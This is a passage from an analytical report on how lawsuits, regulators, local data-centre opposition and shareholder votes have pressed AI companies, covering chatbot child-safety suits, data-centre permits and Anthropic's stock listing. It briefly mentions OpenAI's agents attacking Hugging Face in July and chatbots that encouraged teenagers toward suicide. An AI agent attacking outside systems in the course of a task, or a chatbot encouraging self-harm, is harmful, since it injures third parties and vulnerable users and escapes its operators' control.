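| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify to the Senate; more families sue Character.AI | | Age estimates announced that day; parental controls launched on 29 September |
| 13 October 2025 | California's first companion-chatbot law signed | | |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions | End of open-ended chat for under-18s announced the next day | |
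| January 2026 | Coordination of the ChatGPT suits pending in California | Settlement with five families | Age estimates introduced |
| June to August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI in June | | ChatGPT for Teens |

### Which pressure came first

OpenAI promised parental controls 16 days before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, opened its inquiry, and seven weeks before California passed a law. The FTC sent orders to seven companies under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any of them of breaking the law. The inquiry may have made it harder for OpenAI to delay the controls, but it cannot explain why OpenAI promised them.

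OpenAI had another reason to hurry, though. Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general who could block its restructuring, wrote to it about the deaths on 5 September. Their letter also came after the first promise, but it may have influenced what OpenAI did over the following weeks.

Character.AI's decision to end teenage chat is harder to attribute to any one pressure, because it followed almost all of them. In response to Garcia's suit alone, the company had added only filters and notices. It ended teenage chat after a judge had let the suit continue, other families had sued, the FTC had written to the company and senators had heard the parents testify. The GUARD Act came only a day before the decision and can't have caused it, but the company could see such a bill coming.

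California's law did not require the ban either. It made companies tell users they were talking to a machine, remind minors to take breaks and have a plan for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. Hours after signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations (Associated Press, *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media*, 2026). Sixteen days later Character.AI went further than the law would require when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Fear of future suits explains the ban better than a wish to comply. Once parents had described the danger in court, the company could no longer tell a jury that it had not known about it, and each teenager who kept chatting was a potential plaintiff.

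The suits also caused much of the government pressure. Delaware and several other states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits the lawsuits with prompting California's chatbot bills.

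### How parents and advocates used the suits

Matthew Raine told senators that a homework helper had turned into a "suicide coach". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) describes the ceremony a year later where Newsom signed Adam's Law, a much stricter set of rules for chatbots and children. Maria Raine brought a photograph of Adam, and several lawmakers spoke through tears. Politicians of both parties talked about their own children, and no petition against Cognition or Google had affected legislators in this way.

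In spring 2026 senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental controls but exempt developers who had only contextual clues that a user was too young. Bereaved parents suggested that the bill catered to "Big Tech", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Parents whose children had been harmed instead supported the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced unanimously that week.

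Advocacy groups and law firms kept the cases in public view. When Character.AI settled, Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, warned against treating the settlement as "an ending", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, opened its press release on three new suits that October with a quote from a bereaved father. One of the suits came from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The family wants OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

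These families could rely on an existing organisation, the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had experience suing social media companies. It represented all five families in the Character.AI settlement and now helps represent the Habibs. The Midas Project had no comparable organisation to rely on when it emailed Cognition.

Some of the resulting laws may be poor. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of "moral panic". Ambrose objects to age verification and blanket bans, which can cut teenagers off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This objection is fair against the GUARD Act but weaker against Adam's Law, which lets teenagers keep using chatbots within limits that a parent can change.

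### Why a lawsuit can do more than bad publicity

In the earlier cost comparison, a lawsuit can raise both the chance that the threat materialises (p) and the resulting loss (L). The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case raised p for the whole industry, because the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Until then, developers could hope to end such cases early by invoking free-speech law or Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

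The potential loss, L, can be very large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had designed its social networks to addict children. For illustration, a 5% chance of a settlement a tenth as large would be an expected loss of $90 million. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing when it launched the teen version. A company selling shares wants to be able to tell investors that it has such risks under control.

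Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, which may show that managers ignored staff warnings. OpenAI can make demands too, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that it had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. As with OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, the loss of sympathy may have outweighed any evidence the company gained.

But a settlement stops the search for documents. Garcia's case ended before a court had decided whether the app's design contributed to Setzer's death, and the public doesn't know what the company paid or whether it promised anything beyond money. Families have every right to settle, but doing so may leave a campaign without the precedent or damaging emails it wanted.

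The remedies required little of OpenAI. Its parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in, and the company estimates users' ages without verifying them. Critics doubt that these measures will be enough. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay called the teen version a step in the right direction but cautioned parents against a "false sense of safety".

Character.AI gave up more than OpenAI did, because long conversations were its whole business, while ChatGPT could restrict them for teenagers and still be a homework tool. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports, citing a court filing by the states, that 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts belonged to people who gave an age under 18. The true share is probably higher than that 10%, since some children lie about their age. Character.AI resisted for a year before conceding, which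 is good evidence that the combined legal threat was serious.

### Sora and the copyright owners

Copyright owners got a concession from OpenAI much faster. On 30 September 2025, the day after it launched parental controls, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Rights holders who did not want their characters to appear had to opt out. Users quickly filled the app with famous cartoon characters, and the owners objected. On 3 October Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get more control, under a system closer to opt-in, and perhaps a share of revenue.

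Character.AI removed Disney characters in 2025 after a single letter from Disney's lawyers. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney that June. Copyright owners do not need to prove that anyone has suffered, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes.

Copyright owners could both threaten harm and offer a reward (h and r in Baron and Diermeier's terms), whereas families have no reward to offer. In December Disney agreed to license characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though OpenAI decided the following March to close the app.

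### Risks that have not yet injured anyone

A person suing for damages normally has to show an injury and connect it to what the defendant did. The injury requirement can be strict even when harm has already happened. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a December 2025 New York ruling that dismissed claims over addiction to online gambling because the state's law requires a physical injury. Nobody can yet bring an injury claim over an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

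The size of such a disaster doesn't solve the problem, because a company can lose no more than it has. If A is the value of the company's assets, the threat it faces is

p × min(L, A)

so any loss beyond A has no further effect on its decision. Character.AI's assets are selling for $44.7 million, which means that a $50 million judgment and a $50 billion one would be almost the same threat to it. OpenAI is worth vastly more, but a catastrophe could exceed even its assets. Liability should therefore work best for harms that are frequent, traceable and moderate in size, and the harms in these suits come closer to that than a catastrophe would.

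State officials have begun to use these lawsuits to seek limits on AI development. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws, mainly over harm to teenagers and other users. They also asked the courts to forbid OpenAI to develop self-improving models without a guarantee that such systems will act in line with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

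These claims still rely on a past accident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the order the states want is meant to prevent future harm, like the one campaigners sought in November in a suit to halt new models. A court may well grant the child-safety requests and refuse the one on self-improvement, since it has far more evidence on child safety. Even so, the states have included a demand about future AI in a case that officials from conservative states were willing to bring.

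### Cases and laws in December 2026

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and skilled staff, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It is impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed. CNA also described the five family settlements as still preliminary, nine months after the companies announced them. Forty attorneys general are negotiating with the company over their own allegations, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued it.

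CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company plans to sell its app to Smirks and Pangs, a new firm backed by the venture fund Octave, for $24.7 million in cash, and to license technology to Disney for $20 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states object that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honour the existing privacy policies or users' requests to delete their data. A judge in Delaware has set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and on 3 December the attorneys general asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The ban on teenage chat was the old company's policy, so the new owner could drop it wherever the law allows.

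OpenAI has far more litigation ahead of it. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, including the Raines', and judges have yet to settle basic questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Several of the twelve cases concern adults. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four more individual suits and a proposed class action over children's data, all from the same week in October as the eight states' complaints.

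OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the states' evidence may predate the August teen version, but the states argue that new safeguards don't prove the product is now safe. A voluntary change can thus reduce future claims without ending existing ones.

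California has replaced the child-safety rules in its 2025 law. Under Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion chatbot. The default settings for a child must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off notifications. They must also turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Companies must determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. OpenAI publicly supported the bill the day Newsom signed it. It had launched its own teen version three weeks earlier, and the law makes rivals bear similar costs.

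New York went further in October with a law that prohibits a dozen features in chatbots that talk to minors, including flattery and claims to have emotions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures on 29 June 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may affect which bills advance,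 though the GUARD Act already had support from both parties.

### Grades for both companies

Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's teen protections each get a 2 because the companies adopted them voluntarily. The settlements are or will be legally binding, but they cannot get a 3 for the product because their terms are undisclosed. The California and New York laws get a 3. They came after the companies' own changes and apply whether or not a company has been sued.

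| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families' suits against Character.AI | Courts, joined by regulators and legislators | Within a day to the first features; 372 days to the announced end of teenage chat | 2 | Company bankrupt; sale awaiting a judge's approval |
| Families' suits against OpenAI | Courts, joined by regulators and legislators | 34 days to parental controls; about five months to age estimates; almost a year to the teen version | 2 | Protections in place; many private suits and nine states' child-safety suits pending |
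| Adam's Law and New York's 2026 law | Legislators | Just over a year after the Raines sued | 3 | Both signed; New York's in force from January 2027 |
| Copyright owners' objections to Sora, for comparison | Courts, through the threat of suits | 3 days | 2 | OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close the app |

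## Local opposition to data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre can oppose it before it harms anyone, whereas the families suing over chatbots had to wait for an injury. The project needs permission from officials they elect, and AI developers cannot train or run their models without data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year. Over one weekend in July, protesters held 142 demonstrations across 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

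### Where objectors can intervene

Local zoning rules set out what an owner may build on each plot. If they don't allow a data centre, the developer has to ask for a rezoning or an exception, and officials usually hold a public hearing before they vote. The Independent's *Big Tech's fast-expanding plans for data centers* describes angry residents now filling these once-quiet meetings in farming towns. In February 2026 the council in San Marcos, Texas, refused a rezoning that a 200-megawatt project needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*. If the zoning already allows data centres, officials have much less room to refuse.

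In that case objectors can try to change the rules or replace the officials. Many ask for a moratorium, which usually stops a local government from accepting new applications temporarily. Tulsa adopted one, and voters in a small Missouri town removed half their council over a data centre.

A utility may have to build new lines and substations to supply a data centre, and a state commission approves the rates that determine who pays for them. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania says data centres raise household bills in two ways: utilities spread the cost of new equipment across all their customers, and extra demand pushes up the market price of power. Objectors can contest the rates before the commission, or oppose permits for a data centre's own gas turbines. Oracle cited force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a company's control, at a New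 Mexico campus meant to serve OpenAI. According to Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had made it harder to secure power.

The local utility usually has to decide whether its pipes and wells can meet a data centre's demand for water. State legislators mostly decide on tax breaks. Ohio gave data centres $2.5 billion in tax breaks between 2017 and 2024, and a 2015 Texas law gives the largest data centres tax breaks for 20 years, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Local hearings can't remove these breaks, so opponents have to win elections.

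### How much has opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion, which roughly matches the total for all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. Heatmap surveyed officials, regulatory filings and local news, and found $260 billion of cancellations by the end of September, half of it in the last three months. About half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their size.

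The firm Relae reported a much smaller figure for the same three months, 16 projects worth $64 billion, though still up from seven projects a year earlier. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

All these counts measure announced plans, and companies announce far more than they build. Some of the cancelled projects might have failed even without opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as to opposition.

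A separate audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that moratoriums had barely affected construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), the moratoriums were likely to delay three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. Moratoriums don't cancel existing approvals, and many cover places where nobody was planning to build. Michigan has 45 of them and almost no affected projects. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned site because the city removed that land from its limits. The audit left out a freeze on state environmental permits in Texas, which could matter much more.

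These results are compatible because opposition mostly stops proposals at an early stage, and most of the capacity due in 2027 was already under construction. Since a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, refusals in late 2026 would mainly reduce what opens in 2028 or later. Satellite images give a mixed picture of what comes next. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that developers started 28% less capacity from July to September than in the spring, but October was the second-biggest month on record.

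### Amazon's campus in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has about 233 data centre buildings, and property taxes on them supplied roughly 39% of the county's budget in fiscal 2026. Amazon, which rents computing power to AI developers and makes its own models, says it has invested more than $63 billion there since 2011. If residents could stop a data centre in Loudoun, they could probably stop one in most places.

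Early in 2026 Amazon paid George Washington University $427 million for a 122-acre campus in Ashburn. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post and Bisnow, reports that this was about four times the assessed value. Juli Briskman, a county supervisor, attributed the price to zoning that made data centres a reasonable expectation. In late July Amazon filed a site plan for four buildings totalling more than 800,000 square feet. Briskman promised to fight the plan "every step of the way", and many residents objected.

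The county and Amazon disagreed about what the zoning allowed. By September Phyllis Randall, who chairs the county board, was meeting Amazon to seek a settlement, and she announced one in October. Under it, Amazon will never build data centres on the land and will turn most of it over to housing and other uses. It will also give the county 25 acres for an arts centre and a recreation facility, and $5 million for housing. Amazon said it still disagreed about what could legally be built on the site but preferred an agreement to costly litigation.

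Amazon gave up roughly $180 million under the terms, if the 97 acres it keeps are worth as much per acre as the other 25. The 25 acres have a stated value of about $65 million, or $2.6 million an acre. At that price, the 97 acres are worth about $252 million, so Amazon lost about $175 million on the purchase, plus the $5 million. The total is large for one site but less than 0.3% of what Amazon has invested in the county. A long fight with the county's supervisors, who may have to approve its future projects, could have cost it more.

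The county also gave up tax revenue. Its data centre buildings each bring in about $5 million a year on average, so four of them might have brought in $20 million a year. At that rate, the county would have collected more than the $70 million in land and cash within four years, although the new housing will also bring in taxes. Loudoun's residents apparently cared more about getting rid of the data centres than about the revenue.

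The day after the announcement, President Trump urged developers to win over communities by paying them a "dividend". Developers had tried this in Pennsylvania. According to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*, a resident said the developers of a rejected project had offered each household $10,000. Some residents thought that was too little for what the project would do to them.

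### What Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In October 2025 Microsoft warned investors that "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" could delay its building. On 13 January 2026 it published *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, which made commitments on electricity, water, jobs, local taxes and AI training. On 11 February Anthropic promised to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause. OpenAI had already made a similar pledge, according to 3DTested's *Anthropic commits to covering the rise in electricity costs*.

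The table compares the two most detailed texts with the main complaints.

| What residents raise | Microsoft's promise | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | To ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover its costs | To pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, and to cover price rises where new power supply isn't yet running |
| Water shortages | A 40% improvement in water-use intensity by 2030; more water returned than withdrawn; published figures for each region | Water-efficient cooling |
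| Tax breaks | No requests for lower local property tax rates | None |
| Noise, diesel generators and lost farmland | Nothing specific | A general promise to address environmental effects |
| A say in whether the project goes ahead | Local liaison staff | Partnership with local leaders |

Both companies dealt best with complaints about the cost of electricity, which were the easiest to settle with money. Neither promised to stay away from a town that didn't want a data centre, as Amazon eventually did in Ashburn. Microsoft's tax promise leaves it free to use state tax breaks like those in Ohio and Texas.

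The promises also exclude a good deal of computing. Microsoft's cover the data centres it builds, owns and operates. Anthropic commits directly where partners develop data centres for its workloads, but is only "exploring" what to do where it leases space in existing ones. This is a large exception because Anthropic has rented most of its capacity from cloud providers.

There is little public evidence that either company has changed what it pays. Microsoft said it would start carrying out its commitments in the first half of 2026, and in April it announced them for Ontario and Québec in *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026). But the examples in its January text, such as more than $25 million for water and sewer works near Leesburg, Virginia, were mostly projects already under way. Anthropic named no agreements with power companies when it made its pledge, according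 to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity infrastructure costs to protect consumers*. In October construction started on a 720-megawatt building for Anthropic in West Virginia. That project should show whether Anthropic pays as promised.

Meta has the most concrete arrangement, a signed agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana for 7 gigawatts to supply its Hyperion campus. Entergy claims that Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years, but Entergy is selling the power, so an independent estimate would be more convincing.

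### Did the White House force the pledges?

Like residents, the Trump administration asked companies for these promises. Shortly before Microsoft's announcement, Trump wrote that the big technology companies must "pay their own way", according to Latitude Media. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reported that in February the White House was discussing a draft agreement with companies, similar to Anthropic's pledge. The administration later turned the idea into a Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

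Trump's demand explains some of the timing but not Microsoft's whole plan. The demand was about electricity, while Microsoft also made promises on water, local taxes and jobs, which had come up at town hearings. Microsoft launched the plan with a signed agreement with a federation of building unions, which it could not have arranged overnight. GeekWire described the plan as a response to growing opposition and reported that Trump had leaked part of it.

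State regulators are a more likely cause of the companies' promises on electricity costs than local opposition, because they can compel payment. Virginia now requires the largest data centre operators to pay for transmission lines that serve only them. In Wisconsin, Microsoft supported a new rate structure that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them. A company that expects such a rule gives up very little by promising to pay.

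Politicians and regulators were themselves responding to angry voters. US electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. In November 2026 voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local contests on data centres, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned against the tax breaks, beat the governor of Texas. So local opposition probably caused the pledges partly through the White House and the state commissions.

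### Could the same opposition win safety measures?

Anthropic said in its stock market prospectus that opponents of data centres were becoming more organised and coordinated across different areas, and that its public visibility could draw particular attention to projects linked to it (TNOnline, *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*). Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was worried. But Anthropic also said it was building up capacity abroad to reduce the risk. It had committed $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, so delays could be very expensive.

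This makes the permit attractive to people who want to press AI developers to test models more carefully or slow down. But the towns that decide on permits mostly want lower bills, enough water and a quiet neighbourhood. Brookings notes that some objectors also worry about AI taking jobs and about the power of Big Tech. Still, a town that held out for better safety testing would be the only one to lose a good offer, while everyone else shared the benefit, so most towns would accept an offer like the arts centre.

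Local officials also lack the authority to regulate how a data centre's tenant develops AI. A zoning board can limit a building's size, noise or water use, because these concern the land. In Grove City, Ohio, a ballot measure in November required approval for developments above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A board that made a permit conditional on how the tenant tests its models would probably lose in court.

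Refusing a data centre permit outright slows a company down, but the company may build elsewhere. It then has a reason to look for friendlier towns but no reason to change its models. A refusal that affects one developer also lets its rivals continue, which increases the competitive pressure against slowing down voluntarily.

Nine states, which together hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments using such pauses to write new rules before developers file any plans. A legislature could include AI safety duties in those rules, which a town board has no legal power to do. Rob Bonta did something similar when he used his review of OpenAI's restructuring to obtain a promise that the company would stay in California. No state has yet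 tried this with data centres and AI safety, and residents might resent a delay over a demand they hadn't made. The attempt would be most likely to work where safety campaigners had already helped residents with their concerns about utility bills and water.

### Grades for the permits and pledges

Denials and zoning bans get a 3 because the law stops the company from building. Amazon's agreement gets a 2 until the county completes the rezoning, which will take about a year and could make the promise binding on the land. Microsoft's plan also gets a 2, mainly for its new policy on local taxes. The electricity pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI get a 1 until a contract or a bill confirms them. This opposition has won nothing on safety, so it gets a 0 there.

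| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local denials and zoning bans | Local officials who grant permits | Varies by project | 3 | Eleven projects stopped from July to September, by Relae's count; national construction still near record levels |
| Opposition to Amazon's Ashburn campus | County supervisors | About three months from site plan to agreement | 2 | Data centres abandoned; rezoning pending |
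| Opposition to Microsoft's building | Local officials, with the White House and state commissions behind them | About three months from its warning to investors | 2 | Extended to Canada; little public evidence of new payments |
| Demands that Anthropic and OpenAI cover electricity costs | The same | Within about a month of Microsoft's plan, for Anthropic | 1 | Anthropic has told investors that its pledge may raise its costs |
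| State rules on who pays for the grid, for comparison | Regulators and legislators | Varies by state | 3 | In force in Virginia; similar rules spreading |

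## Shareholder votes and Anthropic's stock market listing

Campaigners who cannot block a company's permits can buy its shares. Any shareholder with a large enough stake in a listed US company can ask the others to vote on a proposal, called a shareholder resolution, at the annual meeting. Investors have used resolutions to question Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon about AI. Campaigners could not do this at Anthropic until it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, a sale that several groups tried to stop.

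### What a resolution can do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sets the rules for who can file a shareholder proposal. For the 2025 meetings, a shareholder had to have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The company prints the proposal, which can be up to 500 words, in the papers it sends shareholders before the meeting, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it. Most shareholders vote in advance.

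Even a majority vote usually doesn't bind the company. State law gives the board the power to run the business, so shareholders word their proposals as requests, most often for a report. A board that ignores a popular request risks losing votes when its members stand for re-election. That risk is the main reason boards respond to advisory votes, but it exists only where shareholders can remove directors.

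At Meta and Alphabet the founders can prevent this. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a little over half of Alphabet's. Let f be the founders' share of the votes, and s the share of everyone else's votes that a resolution wins. If the founders oppose it, its total is

s × (1 − f)

So a resolution that Zuckerberg opposes cannot get more than 39% at Meta, even if every other shareholder supports it.

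The formula can also be reversed to estimate outside support from the total vote. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their AI would spread misinformation. The proposal got about 17% of the total vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, which means that at least 43% of the outside votes at Meta, and more than a third at Alphabet, supported it. AI proposals got similar support that year at companies without a controlling founder. The union federation AFL-CIO won 37.5% at Apple and 43% at Netflix for reports on how they used AI. At Microsoft, a conservative group won 36% for a proposal on where the company got its training data.

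None of these resolutions passed. Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals in May 2025, including proposals about AI. Boards generally answered that they already published enough. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after an earlier version of Arjuna's proposal won 21% of votes, but it had already promised that report in July 2023.

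It has also become easier for companies to keep a resolution off the ballot. In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed the range of social questions that shareholders could insist on raising. Companies that wanted to leave out a resolution used to ask the staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026, and that a company need only state that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. A shareholder who disagreed had to sue. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already suggested that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to advisory votes.

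### Private talks and well-timed campaigns

Large investors also press companies in private. *Active Ownership* (Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, 2015) examined 2,152 approaches that one investment manager made to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009 over environmental, social and governance matters. The manager succeeded in 18% of cases, after a year and a half on average. Shares in the companies that agreed did about 7% better than expected over the following year, while refusals did not affect share prices.

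An 18% success rate is respectable for conversations that cost little. But the share prices suggest that many of the successful requests were good for the company anyway, so the cost of conceding, C, was small or even negative. An investor who asked a company to delay a model would probably succeed less often, because C would be much larger.

Timing also affects what campaigners can get from shareholders. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGO Activism*, studied about 2,500 campaigns by nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) against US companies. The groups were five to six times more likely to launch a campaign in the week of the annual meeting than in other weeks. Those campaigns brought news coverage, donations and more resolutions the following year, but had little effect on the votes at that meeting, because most shareholders had already voted. Campaigns in the months before the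 meeting increased support for resolutions, and the companies' environmental and social scores improved afterwards.

Groups that campaign early may just be better at campaigning. To check this, the researchers used an index of fashion companies' openness, published each year around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. The time between its publication and a company's shareholder meeting varies for reasons unrelated to any group's skill, and the results were similar. The scores are weaker evidence, since a company can raise its score by disclosing more without changing much else.

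Their model explains why groups still choose the day of the meeting. Suppose a campaign on that day gets publicity worth α to the group, and an early one gets only a fraction v of it. An early campaign can also sway votes, which is worth G to the group if investors find it credible. If π is the probability that investors attach to its being credible, the early campaign is better in that year when

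π × G > α × (1 − v)

With the invented values G = 10, α = 6 and v = 0.5, the group should campaign early once π exceeds 0.3. An unknown group should therefore seek attention until investors take it seriously. In the full model, it switches to early campaigning somewhat sooner, because early campaigns also build its reputation. This supports Johnston's claim that The Midas Project needed a critical mass. But it also means a group can keep holding popular protests on the day of the meeting long after they have stopped being its best option.

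### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It contains the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers. Its cover pages show that those buyers get little power.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The public buys shares with one vote each. According to Infobae's *Activistas protestan contra la salida a bolsa de Anthropic* (2026), only 5% to 7% of Anthropic's shares were due to be available to the public. At 6%, the public would hold about 3% of the votes, or somewhat more because partners such as Google and Amazon own non-voting shares.

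In the formula above, f is 0.501, so a resolution that the founders oppose cannot pass. Shareholders also can't threaten to vote out most of the directors, because the trust chooses them. The trustees are probably a better audience for safety campaigners than the shareholders. But thezvi, in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

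Under the 2025 rules, someone who bought shares on the first day would have to wait a year to file a resolution, which in practice means the 2028 meeting. Shareholders may also be able to sue, which the founders cannot prevent with their votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets investors with $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public benefit. That duty is easy to meet, because a court will accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would approve it.

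### What Anthropic told investors it fears

In its prospectus, Anthropic is unusually open about several of the pressures seen in the earlier cases. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic expects its public positions on AI safety and regulation to affect how the authorities treat it. The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, lost government business, and visa decisions that could affect its employees as possible consequences. It also said that its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, the industry and regulators.

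*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic worries more about those customers than about the Pentagon itself because the Pentagon contract is small compared with its revenue. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September at $35 billion, and the contract was worth at most $200 million, or less than 0.6% of that.

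Nolan lists the reputation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the five risks that stood out. Together with the passage on executives' statements, this suggests that speaking out about safety carries a risk. Campaigners who want chief executives to warn the public are asking them to take that risk, which Anthropic has now described to its shareholders.

In the filing, Anthropic presents its employees as a source of doubt as well as a resource, acknowledging that fear of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" exists within the company. That fear was already public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that, in September, one Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

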